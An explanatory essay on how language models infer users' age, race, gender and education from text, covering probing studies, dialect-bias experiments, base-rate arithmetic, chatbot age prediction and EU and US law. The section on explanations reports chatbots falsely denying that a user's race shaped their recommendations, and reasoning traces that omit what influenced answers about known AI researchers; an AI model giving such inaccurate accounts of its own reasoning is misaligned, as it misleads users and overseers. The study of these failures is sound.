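A model computes its activations from the text, so a probe may recover only what the text already makes obvious. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this on an earlier set of probes that predicted users' traits from conversations with Llama 2. He trained a classifier on counts of words and letter sequences from the same conversations, without using a language model.

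| Trait | Probe on Llama 2 | Word and letter counts |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

Language models had written the conversations while playing users with each trait, so the wording was full of clues to those traits, and the counts did as well as the probes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that Llama 2 forms a picture of its users.

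Neplenbroek and colleagues' design largely avoids this problem. They trained their probes only on introductions, which don't mention miso soup, so word counts from the same introductions could not link it to an identity. The association must come from the language model.

But a probe trained on introductions may not work well on conversations. In neutral conversations, the probes on Llama and Gemma tended to classify users as children, which suggests that they were unreliable on this kind of text. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, built similar probes and tested them on real chats. The probes' F1 scores, averaged over groups, were 0.98 to 0.99 on text with planted cues like those in their training data, but 0.39 to 0.43 on the real chats. The correct labels for the chats were the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user,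 so the low scores mean that the probes often disagreed with those answers. Gemma's 98.8% therefore shouldn't be taken as the share of real miso lovers whom Gemma would treat as Asian.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them, because it shows whether they affect what the model writes. Holmov and colleagues trained two small matrices to compress the activations into 128 numbers that preserve the model's answers about the user. They then shifted those numbers, for example from "male" towards "female", and put them back into the model. In Llama 3.1, this changed the answers about the chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random shift of the same size. In their examples, edits also changed the main character of a story, and lowering the user's apparent income led to cheaper travel suggestions.

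The method is imprecise, since each edit also changed 37% of the answers about other traits. But it shows that these models contain something like a picture of the user, which affects their output. When Holmov and colleagues averaged over all conversations, the default user was male, European and middle-income, though the models gave these answers with low confidence.

### What it means for users

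Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven chatbots. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"), mentioned organisations or activities that people associate with a racial group, or used dialect grammar. The researchers used US government statistics to find the racial make-up of each recommended place.

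Stating a race had a large effect on which places the chatbots recommended. Mentioning organisations and activities associated with a race had a smaller but consistently significant effect. Dialect alone had a minimal effect, indistinguishable from chance in most comparisons, but it did change how the chatbots described the places. Although all users gave the same transport constraints, the chatbots more often praised subway and bus access when the request was in a dialect associated with Black Americans, and emphasised access by car for Asian users.

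Dialect had much larger effects when researchers asked models to judge the speaker. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker. They gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart used "I am" instead of "I be". They measured how likely each model was to continue a sentence about the speaker with particular words.

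The words that older models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which white American students had also chosen for Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives as their strongest associations, but they gave only negative ones for the dialect. All the models were less likely to match speakers of the dialect to prestigious jobs, and in invented court cases they chose conviction and the death penalty more often for those speakers. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

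These were hypothetical decisions by models that are now old. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-class model. The models rated 2,019 tweets in African American English, and crowd workers' standard English rewrites of them, for twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The dialect versions still got worse ratings. The gap was larger when a model rated both versions side by side, which is closer to how an employer would compare applicants.

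Training Llama to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap for some traits when it rated tweets one at a time, but did so less reliably when it compared them directly. Törnberg's audit of 19 models also found that they rated dialect speakers as far less educated. The recommendation study's results seem to differ because a request for a neighbourhood doesn't require a model to judge the speaker.

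### Groups that a model overlooks

Models misidentify some groups more often than others. Lafargue and colleagues tested seven small and medium-sized open models on 10,808 songs and compared how well they recognised singers from six world regions. The most accurate model identified the singer's region 44% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing, and the singer's gender 76% of the time. Several models defaulted to North America and chose another region only when a song contained a clear clue. For example, the models placed the New Zealand singer Hayley Westenra in Oceania only 9% of the time, but nearly all of them did so for a song that mentions the Waiapu River.

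To measure this unevenness, the researchers introduced Recall Divergence:

RD = (1/K) × Σ |Rₖ − R̄| / R̄

K is the number of groups, Rₖ is the recall for group k, and R̄ is the average recall. Suppose a model recognises 90% of North American singers and 30% of those from each of the other five regions. The average recall is 40%, the recalls differ from it by 16.7 points on average, and RD is 0.42. The models' actual RD values for region ranged from 0.40 to 0.77, and Mistral's Ministral 8B was the most uneven.

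The second measure, Modality Accuracy Divergence, replaces recall with accuracy on a yes-or-no question for each region ("Oceania or not?"). It also accounts for the harm of wrongly assigning people to a group but, like overall accuracy, it can look good even when the model never recognises one group. If the model in the example above labels nearly all its mistakes "North America", its divergence on this measure is only 0.17. A low value on either measure doesn't show that a model is good, since random guessing would score about zero on both. The model with the lowest RD for region was also the least accurate.

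### Helpful adaptation and stereotyping

The main defence of inferring identity from style is that adapting to people is useful. A Black student may want to hear about historically Black colleges, and a chatbot doesn't become neutral by ignoring what people reveal about themselves. In Kantharuban and colleagues' study, White users got recommendations that suited them about as well when their requests gave no sign of race as when they stated it. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that suited them equally well.

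That is a good argument for using what people choose to reveal, but a weaker one for guessing. Suppose 6% of a chatbot's users are Asian, and 30% of them mention miso soup, compared with 5% of everyone else. Of 1,000 users, 18 Asian users and 47 others will mention it, so a model that infers "Asian" from miso soup will be wrong about 72% of the time, even though Asian users are six times as likely to mention it.

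Adaptation is most clearly helpful when the user has offered the information for that purpose, as in "Keep in mind, I am Black." Writing in a dialect usually isn't a request of this kind. A model can also often respond to the need itself, for example by recommending places near a subway to someone who says they have no car, without guessing their race. If two people state the same transport constraints, a difference in dialect is no reason to describe the options differently. Understanding a dialect and replying in a tone the user likes are both helpful, as long as the substance and quality of the advice stay the same.

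Steering people towards neighbourhoods by race is more serious than recommending a bad film, because it resembles the housing discrimination that many American cities practised for decades. Even adaptation that people ask for can be too narrow. When users stated that they were Black, the neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities in the study, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

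Neplenbroek et al. and Kantharuban et al. both argue that users should know when a model has inferred their identity and be able to control how it uses the inference. That control is difficult to provide. Neplenbroek et al. could steer a model's activations towards the identity a user had stated, but steering them towards "no information" made its indirect answers mention the stereotyped group even more often.

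### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Users also can't find out whether race influenced a chatbot's recommendations simply by asking it. Kantharuban and colleagues asked this question after each set of recommendations. The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the chatbots recommended to Black users.

| Model | Answered that race mattered | Answered that it didn't | User gave no sign of race |
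|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

The models' answers were somewhat informative, because the shift was much larger where the model acknowledged it. But some of the denials were false, because the middle column is higher than the last one for every model, and the two would match if all the denials were true.

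The step-by-step reasoning that newer models write before answering can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models tasks unrelated to the user's identity, along with the names and email addresses of different users. The models' answers shifted slightly but measurably for well-known AI researchers. For instance, they reported less confidence that they would do what they had just said they would do. A second model checked the written reasoning and found explicit mentions of the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials. The study tested individuals rather than demographic groups, and the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning.

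A model's explanation of a demographic guess can be clearly unrelated to the guess. The smallest model that Lafargue and colleagues tested cited African American history when explaining its guess about a song by the South African singer Miriam Makeba, then concluded that the song came from Asia. Two other models cited the song's references to white and black men as evidence of the singer's gender, but one concluded that the singer was a man and the other that she was a woman. A model generates an explanation like any other text, by producing words that fit what came before, and many different explanations would fit the same guess.

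Explanations can still suggest what to test, at least when someone reads a lot of them. Lafargue and colleagues found that the models' explanations for wrong guesses about region often cited a song's themes and emotions, so they told the models to ignore both. Accuracy rose slightly, and Llama's RD fell from 0.69 to 0.46.

A language model's admission of bias is no better evidence of what drove its guess than a denial. After each matching session, Lee revealed the correct labels and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and was also the least accurate. Each session started afresh, so the model couldn't have learned from these explanations, but being able to describe the mistake didn't mean it was less likely to make it. Changing only a text's style and running the model again gives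 better evidence.

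## What a prediction justifies saying or doing about a person

Even a model that relies on valid cues and stays accurate on new data gives only a probability that a person has a trait, and that probability depends heavily on how common the trait is. Suppose a program that detects under-18s is right 90% of the time for both minors and adults. A website runs it on 1,000 users, 50 of whom are minors. The program correctly flags 45 of the minors and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 adults. Only 45 of the 140 people it flags, or 32%, are minors.

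The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

share of flagged people who are minors = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

Here h is the share of minors the program flags, f is the share of adults it flags by mistake, and π is the share of minors among all users. With h at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the same program gives very different results on different sites:

| Minors among users | Minors among flagged users |
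|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

Test collections often belong near the top of this table. Teenagers make up 43% of the blog corpus, for example, so a "teenager" prediction is much more likely to be right there than on a site for homeowners. On the site where 5% of users are minors, the program could wrongly flag no more than about one adult in 190 for nine in ten flagged users to be minors.

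The flag still carries information. It raises the probability that a user is a minor from 5% to 32%, and only 5 of the 860 people the program doesn't flag are minors. Whether 32% is enough depends on what the website does next. Suppose missing a minor is k times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult. If a user has probability p of being a minor, restricting them is the better choice when kp > 1 − p, which works out as

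p > 1 / (1 + k)

If missing a minor is four times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, the website should restrict anyone with more than a 20% chance of being a minor, including the people at 32%. If a wrong accusation is nine times as bad as a missed lead, a detective should wait until the probability reaches 90%. A guess that justifies a content filter can therefore be far too weak to justify an arrest. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, which several of the models that read the three exam answers didn't provide.

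### Causes and categories

Training data show who used a word but not why they used it, so a feature's success as a predictor is a poor guide to causes. Age, or something that comes with age, may influence the text, but changing the text doesn't change the writer's age. A classifier's weights are also a poor guide to causes. If "exam" and "revision" nearly always appear in the same posts, some training procedures will put almost all the weight on "exam" and almost none on "revision", even though young writers favour both words equally.

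The predicted traits are partly conventions. A person's date of birth is a fact, but researchers choose the age brackets, and those who put 33-year-olds and 47-year-olds in one group have decided in advance that they belong together. The line at 18 is a legal one, and people's writing doesn't change on that birthday, so a detector of under-18s will probably make many of its mistakes on people aged 16 to 20.

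Ethnicity is less fixed than age. *America's Churning Races* (Liebler, Porter and colleagues, 2017) linked the answers that 162 million people gave in the 2000 and 2010 US censuses, and about 6% had reported a different race or Hispanic origin the second time. The categories change as well. In 2024 the US government decided to add "Middle Eastern or North African" to its standard list, so an Egyptian American whom the old rules counted as White now has a separate category. A classifier trained on the old labels would misclassify her under the new ones, even if her writing had not changed.

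*Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* (Larson, 2017) advises researchers to explain what they mean by gender and how they assigned people to its categories, and to leave it out of studies that don't need it. Larson suggests that this may also apply to race. The advice seems to fit ethnicity labels particularly well, since they may record either a person's actual ethnicity or how others perceive it.

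### Harms

People who post under a pseudonym have usually decided what to reveal about themselves. A model that infers the rest overrides that decision without their knowledge. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me!*, point out that requests to guess a writer's traits pass through models' safety filters because they look harmless, and that writers often have to protect themselves. Their own defence takes work that few people will do before an ordinary post. It finds the words that give a person away, rewrites them, and then adds a string of text that pushes a model to refuse. On open models this cut the accuracy of guesses from around 50% to below 5%. Finding the string requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so only the rewriting is available for closed models.

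A correct guess can do more harm than a wrong one, for example if it reveals the ethnicity of someone whose neighbours are hostile to their group. Wrong guesses also do harm, and they affect some groups more than others. Suppose that 100 of the 950 adults on the website are students or teachers. A new detector wrongly flags 30% of them, because they write about exams, and 4% of the other 850. That makes 64 mistakes, so the website can truthfully report that it misjudges under 7% of adults, even though nearly half of the mistakes affect the students and teachers, who are about a tenth of the adults. A language model that treats African American English as a sign of poor schooling would similarly concentrate its errors on people whom employers and landlords already treat worse.

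Publishing a correlation can also harm people whose writing nobody analysed. A headline such as "People without degrees swear more online" describes hundreds of millions of people, even if the data came from a thousand Twitter users whose schooling the researchers had inferred from their jobs. In *These Are Not the Stereotypes You Are Looking For*, Koolen and van Cranenburgh (2017) studied Dutch literary novels. Programs can tell male from female novelists fairly well, but genre and intended audience may account for the difference. They warn that such classification invites essentialism, the belief that men and women write differently because of what they inherently are.

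### Reasons to predict anyway

The best argument for predicting these traits is that discrimination can go undetected without it. A company can't check whether its hiring software treats Black applicants worse if it doesn't know which applicants are Black. US rules generally bar car lenders from asking about a borrower's race, so when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau investigated the lender Ally, it estimated race from surnames and addresses. Ally agreed in 2013 to pay $98 million over higher charges to minority borrowers. Industry-funded researchers later argued that the method overstated the number of Black borrowers.

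Text could serve the same purpose where there are no names or addresses, though the audit would be rougher. Suppose software approves 80% of one group and 60% of another equally large one, and a profiler labels 80% of each group correctly. The audit will find approval rates of 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Here the profiler's errors make the gap look smaller. But if the software marks people down for writing in a dialect, and the profiler uses the same dialect to decide who is Black, the profiler will pick out the applicants the software treats worst, and the audit can overstate the gap. In either case the audit mostly measures how the software treats people who write in a certain way, which may be worth knowing in itself.

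Social researchers are in a better position, because they often need only the size of a group. The program that was right 90% of the time flagged 14% of users when 5% were minors, but anyone who knows its error rates can undo the damage:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (h − f) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The corrected estimate is exactly right, but the researcher still can't say who the minors are. The correction is also only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the program wrongly flags 12% of adults on a new site and the researcher assumes the old 10%, the estimate comes out at 7.4%, which is about 50% too high. Profilers often fail on new data, so a researcher would need to measure the error rates again on a sample from the new site.

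Police sometimes use such inferences to narrow a list of suspects. The linguist Roger Shuy examined a ransom note that misspelled "cops" and "daughter" but spelled "precious" and "diaper" correctly, and he concluded that the writer was an educated person pretending not to be. The note also told the family to leave the money on the "devil strip", a name people around Akron, Ohio, use for the grass between pavement and road. One of the suspects was an educated man from Akron, and he confessed. The inference was useful because the police already had a short list. Without one, it would have described tens of thousands of people. Linguists also tell this story more often than those in which the profile pointed to the wrong man, so it is weak evidence of how often such profiles succeed.

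### Age prediction in chatbots

Companies now use prediction on the largest scale to protect minors. In September 2025, after news stories and lawsuits linked chatbots to teenagers' suicides, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would guess its users' ages and might ask some of them for identification. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes the company calling this a "privacy compromise for adults" but a "worthy tradeoff". The rollout began in January 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August the system has automatically placed users it takes for minors in a separate version of the chatbot, which must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

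OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals ChatGPT uses to predict age as account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people talk about. Neither page mentions writing style, so the system does author profiling only in part. Topic is the signal with the worst record in profiling studies. A teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT on weekday afternoons discusses the same topics as a pupil, perhaps at the same hours, though a long-standing account might help the system recognise her as an adult. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* puts the system in the same category as the one YouTube already uses.

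Published error rates are scarce. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (The Decoder, March 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. The figure predates the teen version, and the error rate may have fallen since. OpenAI says on its help page that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate.

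There seems to be no published figure for how often the system mistakes adults for minors, and without it nobody outside OpenAI can work out how likely a flagged user is to be a minor. Suppose a tenth of users are minors and the system catches 88% of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of adults, about 66% of the people it flags are minors. If it wrongly flags 15%, the share falls to 39%. OpenAI has said that when it isn't confident about someone's age, it defaults to the safer experience. In terms of the rule above, it has set k high and accepted that it will misjudge more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were ending up in teen mode, and that some thought the process for leaving it invaded their privacy.

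An adult misjudged as a teenager keeps their account, but with the teenage restrictions, and gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, does the check and may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and then stops predicting that person's age. An adult who objects to the prediction can end it only by giving Persona better evidence of their age, because the prediction can override the date of birth they gave at sign-up.

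Anthropic's mistakes do more harm to adults. Its chatbot, Claude, is only for people over 18, and Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the company disables accounts that show "indicators of minor activity". It reinstates people who pass an age check run by another company, Yoti, using a selfie, an ID document or Yoti's app. heise online's *Youth protection* reports that Anthropic looks for "subtle signs", but that description is too vague to judge how reliable the signs are. In *Help with age verification* (2026), a post on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, one person described a selfie check that never recognised their face. They feared losing the account and all its conversations when the verification link expired after 28 days. One post can't show how often this happens, and an ID document might have solved the problem, but the post does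 show that the remedy, like the prediction, can fail some people more than others.

Whether any of this is worthwhile depends on how well the teen version protects teenagers. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media with more than 4,000 prompts, some of them sent before the August launch. Testers posing as children on accounts linked to a parent discussed self-harm or an eating disorder, in some cases for an hour, and the parent got no alert. Some of the other safeguards worked. The missed alerts don't look like errors of age prediction, since the link to a parent should have established that the user was a minor. But they weaken the argument for accepting that some adults will be misjudged, because a high k makes sense only if identifying a minor helps the minor.

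New laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass them on to app makers, and Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that Claude's mobile app now relies on this information there. This replaces a guess based on behaviour with a record, though people worried about privacy may not like it any better.

### Which guesses people accept

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, May 2026) reports a study of 18 regular ChatGPT users. They uploaded their chat histories to a tool that listed things a language model could conclude about them, such as their goals, relationships and personality, along with the messages behind each conclusion. Each participant chose six inferences, and the tool added six that it rated as especially sensitive. One person had only eleven, so the researchers collected ratings of 215 inferences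 in total.

Participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Discomfort was greatest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising, a combination the researchers call the "creepy corner":

| Rating of the inference | Number | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Least intrusive and least surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
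| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

People could apparently tolerate a system having private information if they understood how it got that information. Otherwise, they worried about what else it might infer.

Participants did not always find accurate inferences useful or comfortable. They rated 166 inferences as accurate, but said that 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Twenty-two inferences were both wrong and uncomfortable. The tool had attributed details from a job advertisement to the participant who pasted it in, mistaking text the person had handled for information about the person. But 15 other inferences were accurate and still uncomfortable, including one about legal records that touched on a participant's gender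 identity. A more accurate model would avoid the wrong inferences, but it could easily make more of the accurate ones that people find uncomfortable.

Participants' comfort with an inference depended most clearly on who used it. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI company improving its own conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services that take actions on a user's behalf. Participants thought of the company as a party they had made a deal with. Even the nine with strong privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the company.

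The 18 participants knew AI well, mostly used it every day, and were willing to run their chat histories through a research tool, so the public is probably less relaxed about such inferences. They were also judging themselves in private. Someone who learns that an employer has inferred their ethnicity from a cover letter has not agreed to any exchange. I expect any sample would distinguish, as these participants did, between correcting a wrong inference and restricting the use of a right one, because the two complaints need different remedies.

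### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Bräutigam's *What is in a name?* quotes the list in Article 9(1), which includes data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Age, gender and education aren't on the list, but they are still personal data, so anyone who infers them about an identifiable person needs a legal basis and has to take reasonable steps to keep them accurate.

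In a 2022 judgment, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered whether the ban extends to traits that someone could only deduce. The case, C-184/20 *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. Heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, and the Chief Ethics Commission had to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself.

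Article 9 protects data "revealing" ethnic origin and data "concerning" sexual orientation. The word "concerning" seems to require a more direct link, but the Court treated the two alike because a narrow reading would weaken the protection the law was meant to give. It held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data.

The argument is easier for ethnicity, because the Court accepted that "revealing" naturally fits facts that emerge by deduction. That case was about names, not prose, but a program that labels identifiable people's ethnicity from their posts makes the same kind of deduction. Frequent wrong guesses would not be a defence, since the Court held in a 2023 case against Meta, C-252/21, that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The limits of this reasoning are less clear. Almost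 any long text might reveal its writer's ethnicity to a good enough model, and it would be strange if every forum needed explicit consent to store its posts.

In the Lithuanian case, the Chief Ethics Commission argued that it needed to publish the declarations because it lacked the staff to check them all. The Court replied that a shortage of resources can't justify interfering with fundamental rights. A public agency that infers people's ethnicity because asking them would take too long should expect a similar answer.

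The EU's AI Act, a separate law, bans some uses of AI outright, including some systems that categorise people by their biometric data (Article 5(1)(g)). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists five conditions that must all hold for this ban to apply: someone must market or use the system, it must be a biometric categorisation system, it must sort people as individuals, it must do so from their biometric data, and the trait it infers must be race, religious or philosophical belief, politics, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life. Age, gender and education are again not on the list.

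Text alone almost certainly falls outside this ban. Future of Privacy Forum notes that sorting people by their social media activity isn't biometric categorisation. The Act's ban on recognising emotions at work and in schools is a parallel case. It doesn't cover systems that infer emotions from written text without biometric data, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The official interpretation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Oddly, a program that infers a podcaster's race from her voice breaks the law, but one that infers it from the transcript doesn't. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* lists keystroke patterns among biometric data, so a program that analyses how someone types can also fall under the ban.

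A system that Article 5(1)(g) doesn't ban can still be unlawful. The GDPR applies to the transcript either way. The AI Act also sets stricter requirements for systems that companies use in hiring and lending. Article 5(1)(d) separately bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them, whatever data the profiling uses.

### American law

The United States has no general law against inferring a trait, although California's privacy law counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. Federal anti-discrimination law applies to what people do with an inference, mainly in employment, housing and credit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a separate act protects workers aged 40 and over. An employer who ran cover letters through a profiler and rejected the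 applicants it labelled Black would violate Title VII.

Being unsure of a predicted label is a weak defence for acting on it. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing shop had turned down an applicant because it suspected, without asking, that she wore her headscarf for religious reasons. The Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII by acting on an unconfirmed suspicion, because liability depends on the employer's motive. The law is less certain for a misclassified applicant, because some lower courts had earlier refused to protect people whose employer was mistaken about their race.

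*City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) is the case most directly relevant to judging individuals by group statistics. The city's water and power department made female employees pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the statistics, but the Supreme Court ruled against the department, reasoning that many women don't live as long as the average man and that the law protects individuals, not groups. Applied to profiling, this means that a real correlation between writing and sex, race or religion does not justify treating a particular employee as typical of her group.

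Education isn't a legally protected trait, but it can act as a proxy for one that is. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company in North Carolina, where 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, required a diploma for its better jobs. The company couldn't show that the diploma was related to doing the work, and the Court held the requirement unlawful even without proof of intent to discriminate. An employer whose software rejects applicants because their writing seems uneducated could face the same challenge, and its case would be weaker because it doesn't know whether they have a diploma. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such disparate-impact cases low priority. That leaves most enforcement to applicants who sue, and they rarely know that a program has made a guess about them.

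### Before publishing a correlation

Suppose a researcher finds that on one forum 5% of members without a degree have written "alot" for "a lot", compared with 3% of graduates. The researcher should be able to answer the following questions before interpreting or publishing the result.

1. How do we know who has a degree? If the labels came from members' jobs, the finding is about jobs.
2. What does the feature tell us about one person? If 60% of members are graduates, about 53% of the people who write "alot" have no degree, compared with 40% of all members. That is hardly better than a coin toss.
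3. What else differs between the groups? Members without degrees may be younger, may be writing on phones, or may have learned English later in life. The researcher should compare people who are alike in these respects, or say that the data don't allow it.
4. Does the gap appear on another forum, or in another year? If nobody has checked, the claim should name the forum and the year.
5. Could other people find the feature from its definition? Anyone can count "alot". "Careless spelling" needs annotators, and a measure of how well they agree.
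6. What is the plainest accurate wording? "Members who reported no degree were slightly more likely to write 'alot'" is accurate. "Less educated people can't spell" is false, since 95% of them never made the mistake.
7. Does the study need the trait at all? Someone who is building a spelling checker can count the error without knowing who went to university.
8. Have any of the people described read the claim? Members without degrees might point out that on this forum "alot" is a running joke.
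9. Who might apply the result to individuals, and could those individuals find out and object? An employer might turn this one into a filter for job applications. The researcher can't prevent that, but can put the 53% in the abstract beside the main finding, so that the employer at least has no excuse for thinking the filter works.
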